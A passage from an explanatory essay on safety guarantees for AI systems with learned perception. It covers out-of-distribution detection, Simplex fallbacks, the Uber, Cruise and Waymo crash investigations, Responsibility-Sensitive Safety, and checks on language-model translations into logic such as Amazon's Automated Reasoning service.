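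Collecting more data in clear weather makes the intervals less likely to include the miss rate in fog. With 200 misses in 10,000 images, the interval narrows to about 1.7% to 2.3%. The shield can then safely allow more actions in clear weather because the estimate is better there. The intervals allow for rates that differ from the estimate, but only by as much as ordinary sampling error. Scarbro and Mangal's claim that this makes their model robust to deployment shift therefore holds only for shifts that small. A developer who expects fog has to measure the miss rate in fog or widen the interval to include it.

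Carr and colleagues' shield would keep its guarantee here, because its model already includes "pedestrian present, none reported" as a possibility, and the guarantee doesn't depend on whether this happens 2% or 15% of the time. The guarantee would fail only if fog caused a kind of misreading that the model excludes. But a pedestrian always remains possible after a report of an empty crossing, so the shield might never let the car drive on.

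### Detecting that the rates have changed

The interval shield gives no warning when its premise fails, because measuring a misreading rate requires knowing the true states. The extractor's outputs may hardly change. For example, if 5% of images contain a pedestrian, fog reduces the share in which the extractor reports one from 4.9% to about 4.3%, but the same drop could occur because fewer people go out in bad weather.

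Labelling recent images would help show whether the extractor's miss rate is still 3.1% or has risen to 15%. The extractor would miss the pedestrian in eight or more of 100 images about 1% of the time at the lower rate, and about 99% of the time at the higher one. But the car would have driven through the fog before anyone had labelled the images.

An automatic monitor might react sooner if it can detect out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs that differ from the training data. Such a detector usually gives each input a score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies when a detector can learn this task from familiar data alone. The paper defines the task as learnable if some method, given enough training data, performs as close as desired to the best available detector, whatever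 unfamiliar data from a given range it is later tested on.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is provably not learnable if that range is unrestricted. One reason is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, so the same image could belong to either group. Even if they never overlap, the task is impossible under some conditions. The training data contain no unfamiliar examples, so training produces the same detector for two situations that differ only in their unfamiliar images, although each may need a different one.

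For a common type of neural network, Fang and colleagues find that if familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detecting the unfamiliar ones is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet this condition, since each pixel has a limited number of values. But the guarantee holds only as the training data grow without limit, and the number of possible photographs is enormous. More usefully, they also find that detection is learnable when the unfamiliar images clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

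Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the existing theory "highly pessimistic" and note that detection works reasonably well in practice. They show that several of the negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, a weaker standard that lets the amount of data needed vary from case to case. This is encouraging for research on detectors but less helpful for a safety guarantee, because a developer who doesn't know which conditions the car will meet may not know whether there is enough data.

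This theory also fits fog imperfectly, because Fang and colleagues define unfamiliar inputs as members of new classes, like the earlier horse on the road, whereas a pedestrian in fog only looks different. For the shield, a detector has to indicate whether the extractor is still about as accurate on such images as before, and an image can look unusual without being hard to interpret. A detector might flag a freshly painted crossing and miss a slight glare that hides people.

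False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. If it wrongly flags 1% of normal images and the car processes ten images per second, it raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average. To reduce false alarms, the developer could have the monitor raise an alarm only when, say, half of the last 100 images are flagged. This would work for fog, which lasts for minutes, but would miss a single pedestrian in an unusual costume.

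When the shield updates its belief, it also computes how probable the latest output was under its model of the dynamics, so a developer could set an alarm for very improbable outputs. The alarm would catch erratic misreadings, such as the extractor placing the plane on the far left, then the far right, then the far left again. It would miss a pedestrian whom fog hides in every image, because steady reports of an empty crossing are highly probable under the model.

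### Switching to a simpler controller

An alarm is useful only if the system can then do something safe. Simplex architectures are an established way to provide that safe response. Engineers first used them to test new controllers on safety-critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a Simplex system as having a high-performance controller without safety guarantees, a simple safe controller for dangerous situations, and a monitor that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller doesn't have to do the whole job. In a car, it might only brake and stay in lane.

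A shield could also use this kind of fallback when it is stuck. Scarbro and colleagues mention taking another reading, going straight, stopping or alerting a human operator, but they leave these options out of their study. Their experiments therefore don't show how safe a stuck run is, because that depends on the fallback.

The system must switch to the safe controller while that controller can still bring it back to safety. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain that this limits the high-performance controller's freedom. Engineers certify a region of states from which the safe controller can recover the system, and the high-performance controller may act only inside that region. A cautious estimate of the region causes unnecessary switches, so Jäger and colleagues enlarge it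 by choosing among several safe controllers according to the situation. They report that their mobile robot stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults, including when the high-performance controller had learned by imitation.

However, the monitor usually bases its decision on the system's state. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), for example, it checks the current state and the action that the high-performance controller proposes. If the state comes from the same extractor that missed a pedestrian, the pedestrian will not trigger a switch.

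Adding a second neural network may not solve this. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that copies of a learned component, and even different versions of it, tend to share faults, and recommends using different algorithms or types of sensor instead. The paper applies the Simplex idea to perception, so that a safety component can correct the learned component's output. For the car in fog, the safety component could use a radar that detects obstacles without classifying them, since fog affects radar much less than it affects cameras. The developer would still have to measure how often the radar misses a pedestrian, and how often both sensors miss the same one.

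Even a perfect second sensor helps only if the car has enough room to stop. If fog prevents all the car's sensors from detecting a person more than 10 metres away, the car from the earlier braking example can stop in time only below about 43 km/h, even if it brakes instantly. The monitor therefore has to detect the fog and slow the car before a pedestrian comes within range.

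## What happens when the rules leave something out?

Fog can hide a pedestrian from a car whose rules would have made it stop. A car can also fail when its sensors detect everything that matters, if no rule fits the situation or its list of concepts has no entry for the object on the road. A more accurate extractor cannot supply the missing rule or concept, because it only reports concepts already on the list.

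### Exceptions without end

McCarthy later named this difficulty the qualification problem. In *Circumscription* (1980), he discusses a puzzle in which travellers must cross a river in a rowing boat. The boat can take them across only if it has oars, the oars are unbroken and the boat doesn't leak. McCarthy points out that the list of requirements never ends, because anyone can think of another that the rule's author left out. His 1958 premise that one can drive anywhere within the county has the same gap, since it fails when the battery is flat or a bridge is closed.

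McCarthy's remedy, circumscription, lets a program assume that the only obstacles are those that follow from the facts it has. The driving rule could then read "go if there is no pedestrian, no red light and nothing abnormal", and the program would take "nothing abnormal" as true until it could derive the opposite. The developer would not have to list every exception in the rule itself. But an exception takes effect only if the extractor can report it and some statement marks it as abnormal. If a power line lies across the road and the extractor has no concept for power lines, the program assumes that nothing is abnormal and the car drives on. If the program instead had to prove that nothing was abnormal, the car would never move, because the program cannot rule out every possible obstacle.

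Expert systems, the rule-based programs that companies adopted in the 1980s, made this a practical problem. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, called such software brittle because it failed on problems its builders had not foreseen. Lenat's group often used the example of a program for diagnosing skin diseases that is given a description of a rusty car and concludes that it has measles. The conclusion follows from the program's rules, and the car does have reddish-brown spots, but the rule lacks the condition that the patient is a person, which no doctor would think of writing down. The group tried to solve the problem by recording such general knowledge in Cyc, the knowledge base that DARPA later cited as still inadequate.

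### A horse on the crossing

The car in the driving example has no concept for a horse, so at a green light it stops if the extractor reports the horse as a pedestrian and goes if it doesn't, and both outputs are valid.

Higher concept accuracy makes this problem worse. A horse is not a pedestrian, so an extractor that is always right about pedestrians reports none, and the car drives into the horse. The earlier bound, under which every wrong output requires a wrong concept, depends on the rules being right for the task. The rules don't cover a horse on the road, so the output can be wrong even when all three concepts are right.

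Many driving systems sort objects into classes instead of answering separate questions about them. If the only classes are vehicle, pedestrian and bicycle, and their probabilities have to add up to 1, the system will classify the horse as one of the three. Adding a class called "other" at least lets the system represent an unfamiliar object, but the same rule then has to cover horses and plastic bags. If the rule is to brake hard, the car will also do so for litter, whereas ignoring every unknown object will eventually lead it to hit something that matters.

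### Tempe, 2018

A test car built by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had such a class. On the evening of 18 March 2018, it killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed how the software had classified her. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

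| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between next lane and static |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the car's path |
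| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Perception failed, since the system never classified her as a pedestrian. But it detected her when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, and from 44 mph the car could have stopped in about 28 metres within its own braking limit. It should also have avoided a bicycle or an unknown object, just as it should have avoided a pedestrian. The misclassification became fatal because of how the system was designed to respond to each class.

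The system predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, so the system treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Whenever an object's class changed, the system discarded its past positions. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but the system kept changing her class and losing the record of her movement.

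The system also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The system could still predict from observed movement that a pedestrian would cross, but only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, so a single correct classification might not have been enough to predict the crossing.

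The rules for emergencies added to the harm. When avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than a set limit, the system suppressed braking for one second to allow time to rule out a false alarm or for the operator to take over. If the collision was still unavoidable after that second, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. It was not designed to brake as hard as it could just to reduce the force of an impact. The suppression began 1.2 seconds before the crash, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

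A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that removing the one-second delay alone would have achieved little. With the old limit on how fast braking could build up, immediate braking would have cut the impact speed only to about 35 mph. With the higher limit Uber later adopted, the impact speed would have been about 24 mph.

Uber's system left out an ordinary case, jaywalking. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and their operators had met people crossing between junctions and been trained for it. The road was dry and lit, and the conditions were within Uber's limits for testing. McCarthy's endless list explains why some omissions are unavoidable, but jaywalking is common enough that any list of pedestrian behaviour should include it.

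Uber later added jaywalking as a possible goal, kept an object's past positions when its class changed, and dropped the suppression. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. That software included other changes too, so the result doesn't separate the effect of better rules from that of better perception. The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. Uber had relied on her to compensate for the system's known limitations.

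### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the impact threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then moved again with her underneath it. In January, Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

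Before the first impact, the Cruise car was correctly tracking both the pedestrian and the other car, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But Exponent found that the software checked only whether either of them would get in the Cruise car's way, not whether they might hit each other.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, adds an example in which an explicit rule might have helped. The pedestrian first took 2.6 seconds to cross the Cruise car's lane, and in that time the car more than doubled its speed because a learned model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California's traffic code requires drivers to slow down or take any other action needed to protect a pedestrian in a crosswalk, so the car may have broken the law. A written rule could have overridden the prediction, although a slower approach might not have prevented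 the later collision.

Experts differ on whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that the car would have had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, roughly when she landed in its lane, and concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable. Koopman uses the same figure to argue that a computer that reacts at once would have had enough time. The car sent its first braking command 0.25 seconds before contact.

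A misperception, a map error and an unsuitable rule all contributed to what happened next. The software chose its response to a collision according to what the car had hit and where. Only the pedestrian's raised leg was in view of the laser sensors, and the tracking data put her beside the car instead of in front of it. The software therefore recorded a side impact, and its rule for side impacts was to pull over to the outermost lane rather than make an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge. The car set off almost immediately and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

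The rule was at fault as well as the car's perception. A correct reading of the impact would have prevented the dragging, but a person hit in a side collision can also end up under the car's wheels. A rule that moves the car without first locating the person relies on information the car may well lack after a crash. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed approval from a remote operator. The pull-over was itself a safety measure, which shows that rules for fallback actions can also be unsuitable.

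Cruise changed the car's response through a recall of 950 vehicles in November 2023. According to NHTSA, the federal regulator for vehicle safety, the company said the car would have remained stationary with the new software.

The rules that worked did not depend on recognising a person. When the software lost track of the pedestrian, it still detected that something occupied the space ahead, and braked. It responded to a collision with anything other than a motor vehicle as it would to a collision with a pedestrian, which is the opposite of Uber's rule for "other". Exponent therefore did not count the unstable classification as a cause of the dragging. The dragging ended when the wheels' speeds stopped matching, which put the car into a degraded state that made it stop. According to Koopman, it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

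### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, issued its first recall in February 2024, after two of its cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle across two lanes. Waymo said its software had mispredicted the pickup's motion because the pickup and the tow truck persistently faced different directions. The cars detected the pickup, but their model of how vehicles move did not fit it. Waymo issued another recall in June 2024, after one of its cars hit a telephone pole at low speed. The software had detected the pole but assigned it a low damage score.

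Waymo's school-bus recall is harder to classify. All US states require drivers to halt for a school bus stopped with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. From the start of the 2025–26 school year, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported Waymo cars passing such buses. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* reported that Waymo had found a contributing software issue and updated its cars by 17 November. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company called its fixes sufficient. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the affected software was first released on 20 August, which suggests that the fault came from a change to the software rather than a change on the roads.

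However, Education Week (2026) reports that, according to the district, violations continued after the recall, with 23 incidents documented by late January. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary details of an incident on 12 January. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

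In that incident the car evidently had a suitable rule, because it stopped and sent a query about the concept on which the rule depends. A person supplied the wrong value. A system with a human connected to it therefore still depends on correct concepts, though the human can now be the one who gets them wrong. The earlier violations may have had a different cause, since a recall can correct a behaviour without revealing whether recognition or a rule produced it. The NTSB's investigation was still open in September 2026.

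### What these cases can support

All these systems mixed learned and hand-written parts. Cruise, for example, predicted motion with a deep neural network but chose its response to a collision from fixed categories. The cases therefore can't show how a system that cleanly separated the extractor from the reasoning layer would have behaved.

Accident investigations also lack a comparison group, because they examine failures and nobody knows how often the same rules prevented harm. Uber suppressed emergency braking because it feared that false alarms would trigger extreme manoeuvres. This concern was reasonable. Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode, 25 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the test car, although the NTSB does not link them to needless braking.

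The reports do support one benefit that advocates claim. Investigators could identify the rule that discarded past positions and the rule that made the car pull over, and the companies could change them, though only after somebody had been hurt. An equally specific cause would have been harder to find if the same behaviour had been spread over the weights of a network.

### Rules that come with a proof

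Nobody had proved that these cars' rules would keep people safe in traffic, so the crashes are not evidence against formal guarantees. A developer who wants a guarantee would choose rules simple enough to analyse, state assumptions about other road users, and prove that following the rules prevents collisions under those assumptions.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, did this in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, turns common-sense duties into formulas. For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is

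d = v_r × ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

or zero if this is negative. The rear car travels at v_r and the front car at v_f. The rear car needs a response time ρ, during which it may still accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b or harder, while the front car never brakes harder than B. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

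For two cars travelling at 50 km/h, with ρ = 0.5 seconds and a = 3, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the safe gap is about 25 metres. If the rear car keeps at least that distance and responds as required when the gap becomes too small, it cannot hit the front car, whatever the front car does within its limit. Similar rules cover sideways movement, right of way and places where a parked car could hide a pedestrian. The paper argues by induction over time that a car obeying all the rules never causes an accident, and that there would be no accidents if every road user obeyed them.

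The rule is a good answer to part of the qualification problem. Its single limit on braking covers every reason the car ahead might brake, such as a ball, a dog or a driver's heart attack, including reasons nobody has thought of. It also depends more on positions and speeds than on the type of vehicle, so a car that mistakes a van for a lorry can still keep its distance.

The model is about responsibility. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that absolute safety is impossible, since a car boxed in by others cannot escape if one of them swerves into it. They therefore require the car to anticipate only reasonable behaviour from other road users. Another car threw the San Francisco pedestrian into the lane, which probably falls outside that requirement, so a car could obey every formula and still hit her. The formulas for approaching other road users also don't cover whether a car should move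 after hitting someone.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, extends the approach from driving to AI systems in general. It proposes three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For a car, the world model would describe how vehicles and people move, and the specification might limit the probability of a collision to one in a billion per hour.

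The main argument for this design is that a proof covers every situation in the model, not just those somebody tested. The system can be an opaque network, as long as the verifier can establish what it does. Because the model and the specification are written down, outsiders can dispute them before an accident. For example, a reviewer who read in Uber's world model that unknown objects stand still might well have objected.

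### The proof covers the model

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson objects that a proof is about symbols, and that nothing in mathematics ensures that the symbols match the physical world. Engineers can prove that a program sorts a list because the program and the list are fully defined, but they have no such definition of a street. Dickson argues that most serious threats from AI involve systems too complex to model in enough detail, such as human bodies and societies, and that nobody could measure their initial state precisely enough. A guarantee about a physical machine also stops holding over time, because parts wear out and people tamper with them.

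The Tempe crash shows that a proof of compliance may mean little. The NTSB notes that the car withheld emergency braking "per design". A verifier that used that design as its specification would have approved this behaviour. Exponent likewise found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the San Francisco crash. Koopman uses the term "functional insufficiency" for cases like these, where the system works as intended but the intended behaviour is inadequate.

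Perception is also hard to specify. In *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2022) ask how anyone could formally specify what a pedestrian detector should do. The specification would have to define which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, and developers train networks because they cannot write that definition. A proof that refers to the network's own "pedestrian" output does not replace the definition, as the ambulance example showed. Seshia and colleagues add that designers may not know all the variables that matter in an environment, let alone their values. Seshia also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, so its proponents know about these obstacles.

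Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead, for example that the car always keeps a minimum distance from any object, and then working out how accurate perception has to be for that to hold. The developer then does not have to define a pedestrian, but still has to show that the network is accurate enough in the conditions of use, a problem that learning theory could not solve in general.

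### How defenders reply

One reply is that a model needn't be accurate if it errs on the safe side. In the car-following example, suppose the rear car is on ice and the front car isn't, so the rear car can brake at only 2 metres per second squared. It then needs a gap of about 54 metres, rather than the 25 metres that the rule prescribed. A developer can restore the guarantee by always assuming b = 2. But the car will then leave 54 metres at 50 km/h even on a dry road, and in a city other drivers will keep moving into the gap.

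A cautious value helps only with quantities already in the model. The developer can assume worse brakes, faster pedestrians or longer response times, and the proof will cover all of them, but no value of b covers a person trapped under the car. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to represent uncertainty about their own structure too, which would help with alternatives the modeller can describe.

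Developers can also check the assumptions while the system runs. Seshia and colleagues propose that the design process should extract the conditions under which the proof holds, in a form that sensors can monitor. The car can then switch to a fallback when a condition fails. The rear car could estimate its grip and increase its distance on ice. The wheel-speed check that ended the dragging in San Francisco worked somewhat like this. It detected that the car wasn't moving as it should, but not why. But the check took several seconds to stop the car and could react only after the pull-over had begun.

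If nobody has stated an assumption, no monitor checks it. Uber's software predicted that unknown objects would stand still, and it did not compare this prediction with their recorded movement. It also discarded that record each time it reclassified an object, so it had little to compare. A reviewer who had extracted the assumption would probably have noticed the problem. This supports the method of extracting assumptions, but the method depends on somebody looking for them.

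The remaining option is to use the system only where its assumptions hold. Engineers call the permitted conditions the operational design domain. A driverless train, for example, does not need rules for pedestrians on the track if platform doors keep people off it. Physical barriers like these are probably the most dependable way to make the world fit the system's assumptions.

On public roads, the limits usually concern places, speeds and weather. Uber allowed its system to drive only on mapped routes, at up to 45 mph, and not in heavy rain or snow. The software enforced the route limit, and the operator was responsible for enforcing the weather limit. Those limits didn't stop pedestrians from crossing between junctions. A map can also be wrong, as it was in San Francisco.

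A limit can target a known gap more closely, but someone has to accept the reduced service. Education Week reports that school districts in Atlanta and Austin asked Waymo not to offer rides during school pickup and drop-off hours. That would have prevented most encounters with loading school buses, whatever caused the violations. According to Axios, when Waymo announced the recall, it said it would not suspend service as the Texas authorities had requested.

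## Does the guarantee survive when a language model supplies the symbols?

A system that enforces a refund policy or a set of security rules may not need a camera, because the rules exist as text. It still has to turn sentences into symbols, and developers now often use a language model for this, then leave the reasoning to an exact solver. *CPUNeSy* (2026) traces this pattern to three systems from 2023, Logic-LM, LINC and SatLM. In LLM-Modulo, a 2024 design that Kong and colleagues discuss, the language model proposes answers and symbolic critics check them.

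### From a sentence to a proof

In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues test Automated Reasoning checks, a service that Amazon sells to companies whose chatbots answer questions about company rules. They use an airline's policy that passengers may be entitled to a refund if their departure is delayed by at least five hours.

Suppose a chatbot tells a passenger whose flight left six hours late that she can have a refund. Before the service goes into use, a language model reads the policy, defines variables such as "delay" (a number of hours) and "refund" (yes or no), and writes the rule

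delay ≥ 5 → refund

where → means "if … then". When the chatbot answers, a language model translates the exchange into a premise, delay = 6, and a conclusion, refund. The solver assumes that the conclusion is false and looks for a way to satisfy the rule and the premise anyway. There is none, because a delay of six hours requires a refund under the rule, so the solver has proved the conclusion. If it had found a way, the conclusion would not follow, and the solver could report that case as a counterexample.

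Now suppose the language model had written delay ≤ 5 → refund. The formula is well formed, and the solver validly proves from it that the airline owes a refund to a passenger whose flight left two hours late. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar flipped comparison to show why a solver's verdict can't reveal a bad translation. The right formula and the flipped one are both free of contradictions, so a check for contradictions can't distinguish them.

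Translation therefore takes the place of perception. The solver's proof holds for the formula, just as a Sudoku solver's grid is correct for the digits it received, and neither program has access to the original. In the driving example, people wrote K and only the concepts came from a network, but here a language model may write the rules as well as the facts. People can review the rules once and keep them fixed, but nobody reviews each customer's question before the solver receives its translation.

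Some sentences also have no single correct translation. An and colleagues found the five-hour rule unclear because it doesn't say whether a passenger who took the delayed flight can claim too. Adding "and did not travel" gives a different formula, and the airline has to decide which one it meant. Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, cite audits that found genuine ambiguity in up to 48% of the sentences in collections used for such translation. Their example is "Every student read a book", which leaves open whether it was the same book. Developers can use translation to find these ambiguities. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes translating the same medical-device requirement several times, so that differences between the formulas expose ambiguities its writers had overlooked.

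### Longer sentences and new wording

A language model that translates sentences into logic faces distribution shift when the sentences are longer, phrased differently or about an unfamiliar subject. Clark and Katz tested the effect of length with three small open models. On three standard collections of logic problems, between 66.1% and 73.6% of the translations matched a reference formula. On a new set of sentences that were built to be hard and contained seven to ten properties or relations each, 23.1% of 3,000 translations matched.

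Of those 3,000 translations, 1,288 were malformed, and a simple parser would reject them. Another 1,020 were well formed but didn't match the reference. A solver would have accepted these, although a few may have been legitimate alternative readings. Clark and Katz chose small models because they were mainly comparing ways to check translations, and larger models would probably do much better. The drop in scores from standard to longer sentences is therefore more informative than the scores themselves.

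Evidence on rewording comes mostly from mathematics. *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025) gave two models mathematical statements to formalize, each in several wordings with nearly the same meaning. The wording affected both how closely the formulas matched the references and whether they compiled. The paper measured the match with BLEU, which scores overlapping text and can penalize a correct formula for being written differently, so the compilation results are the stronger evidence. *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* (2026) points out that benchmarks usually test one wording per theorem. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle customers who each describe the same delay in their own way.

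An and colleagues list numerical tables, cross-references and unstated assumptions as further difficulties in real policies. The airline's policy, for example, begins with a rule that passengers who don't take a flight that operated get no refund, and the exceptions appear much later. The language model translated both parts as strict rules, so a passenger whom the airline had refused to board was both entitled and not entitled to a refund. The solver reported the contradiction and listed the two rules, which made the mistake easy to repair. If the language model had left out the exceptions, the solver would have found no contradiction.

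### Checking the translation

Singh and colleagues compared several ways of finding wrong translations that the solver accepts. They collected 950 well-formed translations of 197 problems. For 260 of the translations (27%), the solver gave the same verdict as for the reference formula even though the two formulas were not equivalent. This share depends on how they assembled the set, so it isn't an error rate to expect in use.

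Each check's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen correct translation above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. Agreement among five translations scored 0.863. A language model trained for the purpose scored 0.961, or 0.955 when problems whose text also appeared in its training data were excluded. The trained model did well, but it is itself a neural network, and its accuracy may fall on unfamiliar text too.

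Another method, the round trip, scored only 0.578 on a smaller set. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a statement into logic, back into prose, and into logic again, then use a formal tool to compare the two formulas. They treat agreement as evidence of a faithful translation. The flipped refund rule shows how this can fail. The formula delay ≤ 5 → refund becomes "passengers get a refund for delays of up to five hours", which becomes delay ≤ 5 → refund again. The formulas agree because the later translations preserve the original error.

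Clark and Katz check the language model's formula without using a second language model. Their tool uses a hand-written grammar of English to list the possible readings of a sentence, converts each reading into logic with a fixed program, and has a solver test whether the formula is equivalent to one of the results. If the tool can't analyse the sentence fully, it abstains.

They then let a reasoning program answer a question only if the tool had certified the question and every premise. The table compares this with using the first translation that ran. In each cell, the first figure is the share of all questions that the system answered correctly, and the second is the share of its answers that were correct.

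| Question set | First usable translation | Certified translations only |
|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 76.5% / 85.2% | 25.5% / 100% |
| RuleTaker | 85.3% / 88.4% | 70.2% / 100% |
| PrOntoQA | 51.1% / 98.6% | 56.7% / 100% |

Certification removed every wrong answer in this experiment, but on ProofWriter it left three quarters of the questions unanswered. The method also needs preparation for each new domain. "The cat" names an individual in RuleTaker and a property in PrOntoQA, so the researchers had to write separate conversion settings for each collection, with help from a language model.

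A grammatical reading may also not be the one the writer meant. In five cases, the tool accepted a formula meaning "no A is P" as a translation of "some A is not P". If a manager wrote that some invoices are not paid, a system using that reading could prove that none are. Clark and Katz say that counting these cases as ambiguous would raise the tool's accuracy on this test to 100%, though they acknowledge that speakers don't normally intend that reading.

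Human reviewers also need help checking formal rules. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) asked people to review changes to formal rules about who may access what in a cloud system. On the hardest part of the task, accuracy rose from 39% to 93% when reviewers had a tool that summarised which requests the rules allowed. Human review of the formulas is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds, unless the reviewer can also see their consequences.

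### Amazon's 99%

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, released Automated Reasoning checks to all customers in August 2025. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" and "provable assurance", and its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the 99% figure. The closest figure in the company's research paper is 99.4% for "soundness", which is a different measure from accuracy at detecting correct responses.

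An and colleagues define soundness as one minus the number of wrong approvals divided by the number of all decisions. They ran the service three times on 563 question-answer pairs about policy documents, which gave 1,689 decisions. It approved 179 answers, ten of them wrongly, so its soundness was 99.4% (1 − 10/1,689). But of the 1,131 decisions on valid answers, only 169 (14.9%) were approvals. Overall, 42.4% of the service's decisions were correct. A service that never approved anything would have a soundness of 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, and also report the share of valid answers approved.

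The paper tests other methods on the same questions. The shares of wrong approvals below are calculated from its counts.

| Method | Approvals | Wrong approvals | Valid answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, three translations must agree | 179 | 10 (5.6%) | 14.9% |
| Amazon's service, one translation | 344 | 27 (7.8%) | 28.0% |
| Language model as judge, three verdicts must agree | 396 | 30 (7.6%) | 32.4% |
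| Language model as judge, with extended thinking | 671 | 49 (7.3%) | 55.0% |
| LINC | 76 | 1 (1.3%) | 6.6% |
| Logic-LM | 243 | 33 (13.6%) | 18.6% |

The language model with extended thinking, which used no solver, approved almost four times as many valid answers as Amazon's service, and its approvals were only slightly more likely to be wrong. An and colleagues reply that in regulated industries a wrong approval is far worse than passing a question to staff. That may justify a cautious service, but a fairer comparison would make the language model cautious enough to approve as few answers as the service did.

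Requiring three translations to agree nearly halved the number of approvals and reduced the share that were wrong from 7.8% to 5.6%. The improvement may have been limited partly because all three translations of an answer use the same translated policy. If that policy contains an error, the translations can agree and the verdict can still be wrong.

People had not corrected the policies in this test. In a separate case study with the airline's refund policy, people spent several hours correcting the policy, which eliminated both wrong approvals and raised the share of valid answers approved from 25% to 45.5%. That study had only 62 test questions, and people had used some of them while correcting the policy.

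Amazon has not published the main test set, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. Independent researchers don't seem to have published a test of the service either. An and colleagues made the invalid answers by mechanically altering valid ones, for example by removing a condition. They caution that real chatbot errors may look different.

AWS's documentation for the product, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, is more careful than its announcements. It explains that accuracy depends on the translation and that a "valid" result covers only what the policy's variables capture. In its example, a student with a fake doctor's note claims to be allowed to hand in homework late. The service might approve the claim if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine. The missing variable has the same effect as the driving system's lack of a concept for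 a horse.

### Reasoning written out in prose

A language model can also apply the rules itself and write out its steps, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. This reasoning is explicit, since a person can read the steps, but it isn't guaranteed to be valid because no mechanism ensures that each step follows from the last or that the final answer follows from the steps.

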